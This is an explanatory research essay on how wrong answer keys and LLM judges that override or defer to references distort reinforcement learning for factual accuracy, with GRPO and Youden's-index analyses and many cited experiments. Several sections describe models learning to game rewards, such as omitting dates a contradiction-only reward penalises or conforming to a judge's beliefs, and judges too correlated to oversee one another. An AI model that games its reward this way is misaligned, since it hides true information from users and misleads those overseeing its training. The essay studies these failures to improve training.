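xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk had promised a massive improvement on Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text. Some early articles were near copies of Wikipedia's and acknowledged this in a notice. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, responded that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist". Researchers at Cornell Tech found that Grokipedia cited many sources that Wikipedia's editors reject, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. To supporters, a wider range of sources is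 the purpose of the project. For training there is a separate difficulty, whatever its politics: checking Grok against articles that Grok wrote would partly measure whether the model agrees with itself.

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. They should also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which is good advice for contested claims. The stated justification is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. The order also lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as examples of ideology in AI. Critics object that scholars debate these concepts and that the order lets the government take a side. Companies may still sell models that don't meet the requirements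 to other buyers.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, go further. They require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. The government presents the rules as a matter of security and social stability, but in practice they allow only one answer on Taiwan's status. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models with ten prompts in Chinese and English, states as fact that Taiwan is a sovereign state and reports Beijing's position as a claim. A model could not be trained both to comply with Chinese law and to look unbiased on this benchmark.

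## When the checking model disagrees with the reference

The reference only partly determines which answers earn a reward, because the reward depends on the checker's verdict. A checker that only compares strings always follows the reference, but most checkers for factual text are language models, called judges. A judge learned answers to many of the questions during pretraining, and it may grade by those answers instead of the reference.

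There are four cases, shown here for the year Ilse Varga left Pécs, which was 1988:

| | Judge applies the reference | Judge overrides the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference is right (1988) | 1988 earns the reward | 1988 loses the reward if the judge has learned another year |
| Reference is wrong (1986) | 1986 earns the reward | 1986 loses the reward, and 1988 may earn it if the judge has learned it |

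*CLEV* (2025) gives an example of a judge wrongly overriding a correct reference. A model answered that Hermann Müller was the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, which matched the reference. The judge, Mistral 7B, marked this false on the grounds that Müller had been chancellor, not foreign minister. He held both offices at different times.

### Replacing the answer key with false answers

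*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges apply a reference that contradicts what they have learned. The researchers took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA and SciQ (a set of science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. They replaced the true reference answers with false ones.

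A random swap replaced the true answer with one from another question with the same type of answer, such as 126 instead of 10 for the number of University of California campuses. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o wrote out the true and false answers as full sentences. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded each sentence twice, once with the true answer as the reference and once with the false one, using OpenAI's grading prompt for SimpleQA.

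A verdict counted as accurate if it agreed with the key. For a given key, let $m$ be the share of matching answers that the judge accepts, and $n$ the share of non-matching answers that it accepts. Each question supplies one answer of each kind, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{m + (1 - n)}{2}$$

This score measures how closely a judge follows the reference, not how well it identifies true answers. When the reference is false, a judge that always accepted the true answer and rejected the false one would score 0%, and a judge that gave every answer the same grade would score 50%.

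On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The separate verdicts on true and false answers explain these averages:

| Judge | Accuracy, true key | Accuracy, false key | Accepts the false answer in the false key | Accepts the true answer despite the false key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
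| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, close to chance, because it rejected most answers, both the true ones and the false ones that matched the key. It behaved as if an answer had to match both the key and its own knowledge. Used as a reward, its verdicts would rarely reinforce either the false answer or the true one. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer more often than the one in the key. GPT-5 followed the key more closely than any other judge in the table and would have rewarded almost every false answer.

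Real errors usually look more like 1986 for 1988 than like 126 campuses for 10, so the plausible swaps are the better guide to training. On these, GPT-4o followed the reference much more often, accepting the false answer for 60.5% of SciQ questions and 79.9% of FreshQA questions. Its own knowledge therefore gives the least protection against the most realistic errors. Lee and colleagues also kept only plausible falsehoods that none of the thirteen judges believed, so these results leave out cases where a judge has learned the same error as the reference and its own knowledge gives no grounds for rejecting it.

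### When judges hold to their own answers

In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key and replaced the key with the judge's answer. For example, the key gave "separationism" as the word for the separation of church and state, and GPT-4o gave "secularism". The gap in accuracy between the original and new keys nearly disappeared. Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges could follow the grading procedure and failed only when the reference contradicted what they had learned.

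The control also suggests that contradicting the judge's answer isn't enough to cause the failure. On these questions the original key contradicted the judge's answer too, yet the judge applied it about as well as the new key. Judges may not have been very confident in these answers, since they had got the questions wrong by the original key.

Two other results fit this explanation. Judges resisted a false key more when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. One such key gave Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. Judges resisted false keys less on questions whose answers change quickly, where what they had learned was probably less settled.

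Prompting did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives to the standard prompt with GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost on SciQ when the key was false:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the key, not outside knowledge | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
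| Write out reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Write out reasoning several times and take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Having the judge write out its reasoning reduced the loss on plausible swaps in all four datasets but increased it on random swaps in three of them. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a verdict that followed the key into one that didn't, and in all 50 the reasoning relied on the judge's own knowledge. In one case, the key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge concluded that the key was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it rejected an answer that matched the key.

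### Stronger judges

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the problem, and their evidence supports this for model size. On random swaps in Natural Questions, Qwen-2.5 lost 23.7 points with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion.

But size is only one part of capability, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. On SciQ's random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Training a model to reason seems to help a lot, although the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model still lost 40.0 points. The benefit probably comes from the training and not just from the extra text, since asking GPT-4o to reason made it less likely to follow the reference on the same questions.

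Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, are more pessimistic about strong models. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a given passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them, the largest gap among six models. They suggest that frontier models may be more biased as judges, but they tested grading with GPT-4o, not GPT-5.2, on 50 examples. GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction.

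Newer judges can also defer too much, as Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They asked judges whether answers cited internet technical standards that were still in force. The judges saw summaries of an old standard and the newer one that had replaced it. In some tests they also saw a line from an official-looking record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as current. The table shows how many of these 24 the judges caught:

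| Judge | Summaries only | With the incomplete record | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges usually accepted the outdated citation without comment, even though they had evidence against the record. With the warning, three of the four judges caught most of the outdated citations they had otherwise missed, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a later document had updated without replacing. With a complete record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation and raised fewer false alarms. Deferring to the record therefore helps judges unless the record is stale, in which case it leads them to miss outdated citations.

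Shah and colleagues tested a judge's reading of two documents against a record, whereas Lee and colleagues tested its memory against an answer key. The results are compatible, and they make it hard to predict how a new checker will behave. Lee and colleagues did not test the checkers used in KnowRL (GPT-4o-mini) or the binary reward (Qwen3-32B). The usual datasets for comparing checkers won't show how these would behave either, because some of the labels are wrong, and where a reference is right, a judge that follows it gives the same verdict as one that correctly relies on its own knowledge.

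### Two readings of an override

Whether an override is a failure depends on what the developer wants from the judge. Lee and colleagues want the judge to apply the reference, and they suggest training judges on examples where the right verdict goes against their own knowledge. This makes sense if someone has checked the reference carefully, or if it contains facts newer than the judge. The grading prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) likewise forbids judges to verify answers themselves, and a fact-checking prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) forbids filling gaps from memory. The prompt in *DARE* (2026) instead invites the judge to combine retrieved facts with its own knowledge, though the judge must still mark a claim false if a retrieved fact contradicts it.

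A developer who wants to reward truth could welcome some overrides. If the reference says that there are 126 University of California campuses, a judge that rejects this answer keeps a falsehood from being rewarded. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges graded worse with a wrong reference than with none, although they occasionally detected the mistake and overruled the reference. The paper measured judges' agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 with a correct human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one.

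A judge that overrides the reference can also block a correct update. If its training data ends before Josh Shapiro replaced Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania, it will reject "Shapiro" even when a newer reference gives that answer, and it may reward "Wolf". The FreshQA results suggest that judges accept new answers more easily on fast-changing subjects. The risk is probably greater when something long settled changes, such as a medical recommendation that doctors had followed for decades.

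Overriding the key also introduces more errors than it corrects unless the judge is very reliable. Suppose the key is right on 97% of 1,000 questions, the judge is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. A judge that always followed its own answer would correct 24 of the key's 30 errors, but it would also replace 194 of the 970 correct answers with wrong ones. A judge that is right 99% of the time would correct about 30 errors and introduce about 10. A less accurate judge could still help if it overrode the key only when it had good grounds for confidence, but Elbadry and colleagues found that models can be fairly confident of outdated answers.

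Without a human-written reference, model judges are least useful on questions they can't answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference to choose the better of two responses, its agreement with human graders was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on questions it couldn't. With a correct human-written reference, agreement on the questions it couldn't answer rose to 0.80.

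Giving the judge more evidence seems safer than letting it rely on memory. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators judged correct but answer-key labels marked wrong. Judges with only the key gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Retrieved facts help only if they don't share the key's error. Reward models that score faithfulness and correctness separately at least show when the two scores differ, and reliability weights can make some sources count more than others.

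### Conformity to the judge

A judge that overrides the reference rewards what it has learned, which may or may not be true. Let $y$ be the model's answer, $R$ the reference's answer and $B$ the judge's own. The reward for an obedient judge, an overriding judge and one that requires both to agree is

$$r_{\text{obey}} = \mathbb{1}[y = R] \qquad r_{\text{override}} = \mathbb{1}[y = B] \qquad r_{\text{both}} = \mathbb{1}[y = R = B]$$

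None of these formulas contains the true answer $w$, which affects the reward only to the extent that $R$ or $B$ matches it. Under the second rule, editing the encyclopedia would not affect which answers earn the reward, but replacing the judge with one that had learned a different answer would. A policy whose answer changed with the judge's would be conforming to the judge, just as a policy can conform to a reference.

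Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how the second rule distorts scores. They graded models on multiple-choice questions, using the answers of leading models in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. The researchers did not train a policy on these grades, but a policy that became more accurate than its judge would lose reward for some of its improvements.

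Adding judges from other companies may not help much. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. If several judges reject the year 1988, they may all have learned 1986 from copies of the same article.

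An encyclopedia is easier to inspect than a judge model. An editor can find the sentence about Varga, see when someone added it and correct it for every later training run. If a judge has learned the wrong date, there is no citation or edit history to check, and the developer may not discover the error until the judge rejects a true answer. The error may also come from the encyclopedia itself. A judge trained on web text from before 2022 could easily have learned that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster, and could keep rewarding that answer after Wikipedia's editors removed it.

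## What a wrong entry does to the training update

Suppose a developer trains a model on the question "When did Ilse Varga leave the University of Pécs?" The answer key, copied from her Wikipedia article, gives 1986, and the checker follows the key. The model writes eight answers. Six give the true year, 1988, and earn 0, while two give 1986 and earn 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so under GRPO the advantages are

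$$A_{1986} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad\qquad A_{1988} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

The update makes 1986 more likely and 1988 less likely, although the model was right three times out of four. Being in the majority doesn't protect the true answer. The rarer the false answer is, the harder GRPO pushes each copy of it:

| Answers giving 1986, out of eight | Advantage of each 1986 | Advantage of each 1988 |
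|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25, which are smaller but have the same signs. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that five modified algorithms, including a version of GRPO that omits this division, did no better than plain GRPO when half the training labels were wrong.

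If no answer gives 1986, all eight earn 0, and the model learns nothing from the question, including the wrong year. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the model can't produce it and active if it can. In practice this is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any year some probability. If it gives 1986 in 1% of its answers, the chance that at least one of eight matches the key is 8%. That chance rises to 57% if it gives 1986 in 10% of its answers, and to 90% at 25%. Repeating the question during training gives the error more chances to be rewarded.

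### Errors the model has already read

A model is more likely to produce an error from Wikipedia than a typing mistake in an answer key, because Wikipedia is also pretraining data. The report on the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, only 0.04% of the model's 6-trillion-token pretraining mix. Even so, large models retain much of what Wikipedia contains.

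*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models retain 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers gave models an article's text up to the point where a fact appears and asked them to complete it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts. The researchers didn't test false statements, but a model that retains accurate sentences this well has probably retained many inaccurate ones too.

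A model can store a fact without being able to state it when asked. The same models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning first, and these failures were concentrated on obscure subjects. With reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. So a model might give the article's wrong date for Varga only after reasoning, which is how models usually answer in RLVR.

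A model can't have learned errors from Wikipedia that were added after its pretraining data ended. It could still guess 1986 by chance, since that is a plausible year for an academic of Varga's age to leave a post.

### Youden's index and the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when a checker makes mistakes and training repeats the update many times. For a single prompt, they divide the model's possible answers into good and bad ones and follow $p$, the probability of a bad answer. The false-positive rate $\delta_{FP}$ is the chance that a bad answer earns the reward, and the false-negative rate $\delta_{FN}$ is the chance that a good answer doesn't. Together they give Youden's index:

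$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

$J$ is the rate at which the checker rewards good answers minus the rate at which it rewards bad ones. A perfect checker has $J = 1$, a coin toss has $J = 0$, and a checker that is always wrong has $J = -1$.

The average reward over all answers is

$$q(p) = (1-p)(1-\delta_{FN}) + p\,\delta_{FP} = (1-\delta_{FN}) - Jp$$

and its standard deviation is $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Good answers earn $1-\delta_{FN}$ on average and bad ones earn $\delta_{FP}$, a difference of $J$. Subtracting the group mean leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it $J/\sigma(p)$. For small steps, and ignoring chance variation between samples, the probability of a bad answer then changes at the rate

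$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out. If $J$ is zero, their share only drifts by chance. If $J$ is negative, they take over.

The equation predicts that for any positive $J$, reward errors slow training but don't change its final result. At $J = 0.5$, for example, the model needs roughly twice as many steps. Learning is fastest when the model is right about half the time. It stops at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives.

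The prediction that only the speed changes assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower $J$ leaves more bad answers at that point. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that longer training may not close the gap in that case. Factuality training normally includes the penalty, so even random checking errors could lower its final accuracy.

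The analysis also predicts that a model will settle on one of several acceptable answers. The answer it already gives most often receives more of the updates, and so becomes more frequent still. Suppose a revised key accepts both Varga and her colleague as the first to synthesize their compound, and the model names Varga in 55% of its acceptable answers. As long as it sometimes gives a third, unacceptable name, training will gradually push it towards always naming Varga, although the reward is the same for both acceptable names. With only eight samples at a time, chance could also lead it to settle on her colleague instead.

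### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for drift. They used unit tests to check each answer, then flipped some of the verdicts at random, independently for each answer. They ran each condition five times for 1,410 steps and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

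| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The runs stopped while the scores were still apart, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly steep for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers that exceeded the length limit and automatically scored zero, which would have lowered $J$ further.

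In the two rows at 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The $\sigma(p)$ term in the equation can explain this. When 87% of answers are wrong, as they were on average at the start, $\sigma$ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. The model should therefore learn about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives, where rewards are rare but all go to correct answers.

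### Why a good average hides the problem

In this experiment, a correct program that lost its reward once could earn it the next time. A wrong entry gives the same wrong verdict every time. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and on each question the model chooses between the true answer and one false answer, which is the key's answer wherever the key is wrong. On the other 95% of questions the checker is perfect, so $J = 1$. On the affected questions it always rejects the true answer and always accepts the false one, so $J = -1$. The average is

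$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$$

Flipping 5% of verdicts at random also gives 0.90, but the equation describes one prompt at a time, so the two cases end differently:

| | 5% of verdicts flipped at random | 5% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average $J$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $J$ where the key is right | 0.90 | 1 |
| $J$ where the key is wrong | – | −1 |
| Predicted final accuracy, no drift penalty | 100% | 95% |

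More training brings the first model closer to the truth on every question, but moves the second model further from it on the affected 5%. The second model learns false answers on those questions as fast as it learns true answers elsewhere, because the equation gives a false answer at $J = -1$ the same learning curve as a true answer at $J = 1$ with the same starting probability.

$J$ is −1 when 1986 is the model's only false answer about Varga. If half of its false answers are 1986 and half are 1985, $J$ starts at −0.5 and falls towards −1 as 1986 replaces 1985. If the model never answers 1986, $J$ is 0 and the wrong key has no effect.

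When a judge doesn't always follow the reference, $J$ on a question with a wrong key is the rate at which the judge accepts the true answer minus the rate at which it accepts the key's answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answers with answers from other science questions, $J$ would have been −0.91 for GPT-5, about 0 for GPT-4o and +0.28 for Llama-3.3-70B. With plausible false answers as references, GPT-4o's $J$ would have been roughly −0.5.

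Gupta and Joshi say that using $J$ in this way requires errors to depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on the question or the wording. Even ordinary checkers don't fully meet this condition. In one study they cite, checking failures were correlated at 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this.

Average error rates can also be misleading when the checker's mistakes depend on the content of the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted near misses. When they halved the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the true value, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but training ended with worse results. They suggest that a one-sided range teaches the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

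### The classical result on random errors

The idea that a learner can tolerate random errors goes back at least to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). Its example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from travellers whose luggage has already been searched. Each traveller's label, smuggler or not, has an independent probability $\nu$ of being wrong. The paper showed that if $\nu$ is below one half, the official can still learn from enough examples by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

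A rule that is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers disagrees with the labels at the rate

$$d(1-\nu) + (1-d)\nu = \nu + d(1-2\nu)$$

The correct rule disagrees at the rate $\nu$, which is lower whenever $1 - 2\nu$ is positive. If errors are equally likely in both directions, $1 - 2\nu$ is also Youden's index, so the old and new conditions are the same.

The theorem doesn't make a fixed reference safe, even at a 5% error rate, which is far below one half. If the same traveller came through twice, the official would get two independent labels, but checking Varga's article twice gives 1986 both times. The official is also looking for one rule that covers everyone, so the correct labels help identify the wrong ones, whereas knowing when other chemists left their jobs is almost no help in working out when Varga left hers. A large model can store each answer separately, so the policy that disagrees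 least with the key may be one that has also learned the key's errors.

Angluin and Laird contrast random errors with malicious ones, where an adversary chooses what to corrupt. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that when errors are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate at or below the share of corrupted examples. Wikipedia's wrong entries impose a similar limit on questions where the learner has no other evidence, even though nobody chose those entries to defeat it. If 5% of the answer keys for such questions are wrong, 5% of the learner's answers will be wrong too.

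Training on other questions can sometimes supply that evidence. Yang and colleagues prove that updates from correctly labelled questions can raise the true answer on mislabelled ones, because all the questions share the model's parameters. The result assumes that the true answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, and that the share of wrong labels $\rho$ stays below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

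Here $\gamma$ measures how much learning one question helps with another, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, the threshold is 33% at $\gamma = 0.5$ but under 5% at $\gamma = 0.05$. The experiments used mathematics, where a method learned on one problem works on many others. For isolated facts such as dates, $\gamma$ is probably much smaller, so there is less protection against a wrong key.

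### Why omission is the safe choice

An ordinary answer key rewards only the false answer to the affected question. Other rewards also give credit for leaving the date out. The table shows what each option earns when the reference gives 1986. The Meta system's factual-precision term is calculated for a biography with five other claims, all supported.

| Reward | States 1988 (true) | States 1986 (false) | Omits the date or says "I don't know" |
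|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, right or wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| KnowRL, final answer | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta, supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| No contradiction with the passages | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of these rewards favours the true date. Under the contradiction-only reward of Chen and colleagues, a biography that gives the false date gets the same reward as one that omits the date. If six of eight otherwise accurate biographies give the true date (1988), one gives the false date (1986) and one omits it, the last two each have an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones each have −0.58.

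Because the model tends to settle on one answer, and the false date and omission earn the same reward, it should settle on whichever it produces more often at the start. A model that learned 1988 from good sources will probably leave the date out of a biography more often than it writes 1986, so it should learn to omit the date. A model that learned 1986 from copies of the article may settle on the false date instead. Models such as Qwen3-8B rarely answer a direct question with "I don't know" before this training, so they are less likely to settle on that answer.

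The reward favors omitting a date even when the reference is right. If a stated date has a probability $c$ of agreeing with the passages, the expected reward is $c$ for stating it and 1 for omitting it. A wrong entry reduces $c$ to zero for the true date, however confident the model is. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages omission.

We should therefore expect a model trained with the contradiction-only reward to avoid subjects on which it knows better than its reference. The effect should be strongest in long answers, where the model can omit a date without the reader noticing. Chen and colleagues found that the number of correct claims per biography barely changed, but this doesn't establish that little true information disappears, because they counted a claim as correct only if retrieved text supported it. If that text repeated the error about Varga, their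 measure would count 1988 as a hallucination and its removal as an improvement.

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model against the wrong article and another against a corrected one, then compare how often each copy mentions the date. Chen and colleagues did not plant errors in their passages, so we can't tell from their results how much of the omission comes from wrong entries and how much from the model's own mistakes.

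## Experiments in training on wrong answers

If the article on Ilse Varga gives the wrong year, a model trained with it as the reference should, in theory, learn to give that year or to leave the year out. Experiments have tested parts of this prediction, mostly on mathematics problems, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a model learned almost as well with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions as with every reward correct. The conclusion from another was that wrong labels are "destructive". Most of the conflict is explained by the different kinds of error used in the two experiments.

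### Image classifiers and random labels

Much of the earlier research used image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard neural networks easily fitted a training set whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks memorized the label of each training image, but did no better than chance on new images because the random labels had no pattern to learn.

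Networks do much better when the data still contains some true labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly, although training on such diluted data requires a larger dataset.

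Counting the labels shows how this is possible. Take 101 images of a 3, one labelled correctly and 100 at random. About ten of the random labels will also be "3" by chance, which makes 11 labels for 3 and about ten for each of the other nine digits. The true label is on only 11% of the images, but it is still the most common one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version of this. If errors are spread evenly over $K$ categories, certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, as long as the share of wrong labels is below

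$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

For ten digits the limit is 90%, and in the example about 89% of the labels are wrong.

As in Angluin and Laird's customs official example, the proof relies on scattered errors and many examples that share a pattern. A single wrong date in a reference meets neither condition.

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) notes that networks often learn simple patterns before they fit the noise. It also found that networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new images. Knowing that a network has memorized a label is therefore little help in predicting how it will behave on other inputs.

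### Rewards reversed at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested the effect of random reward errors in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. The table shows the model's best accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 other problems.

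| Reward | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 5% |
| Correct on every problem | 75.85% |
| Reversed on 40% of problems | 72.02% |
| Given for stock phrases, with answers unchecked | 70.21% |

When they reversed half of the rewards, the reward carried no information and training failed.

The last row of the table helps explain this tolerance of wrong rewards. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of its final answer. Accuracy still rose to 70%, and fell later only because the model kept revisiting its work until it ran out of space. They conclude that the model had learned most of its mathematics in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning brought it out by encouraging a useful style of reasoning. A wrong reward therefore does little damage if the model doesn't need it to learn which answers are right.

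A reversed reward is also a milder error than a wrong answer key. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, four of them right and four wrong in different ways. Reversing the rewards gives each wrong answer a GRPO advantage of +1.00, so no single wrong answer gains much over the others. A wrong key that matches one of the four gives that answer +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. Few problems can have come up twice with reversed rewards, because Lv and colleagues report 150 steps with a batch size of 128, which covers at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems. MATH-500 contains other problems, so its scores don't show what the model learned to answer on the reversed ones.

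Random errors harm weaker models more. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although the theory based on Youden's index predicts only slower learning at that rate. The survey also describes an experiment in which reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, whereas Lv and colleagues had argued that errors on individual answers would only slow training. In another study, which penalized drift from the starting model and fixed the amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. It is safer to say that a strong model can tolerate many random errors than that random errors are harmless.

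### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured its improvement on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
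| The right format | 13.8 |

The same rewards often produced no gains in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues warn in the February 2026 version of their abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in ability.

Researchers still disagree about where the gains come from. *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on how far one step can change a token's probability. Suppose a step can raise a probability by at most a fifth. A token at 10% then can't go above 12%, but a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down. Clipping cancels some of the increases for unlikely tokens and none for likely ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in a code-like style, which seems to help it with mathematics.

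Another explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test that couldn't have been in the model's training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that meaningless rewards activate memorized shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts, arguing that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family also gain.

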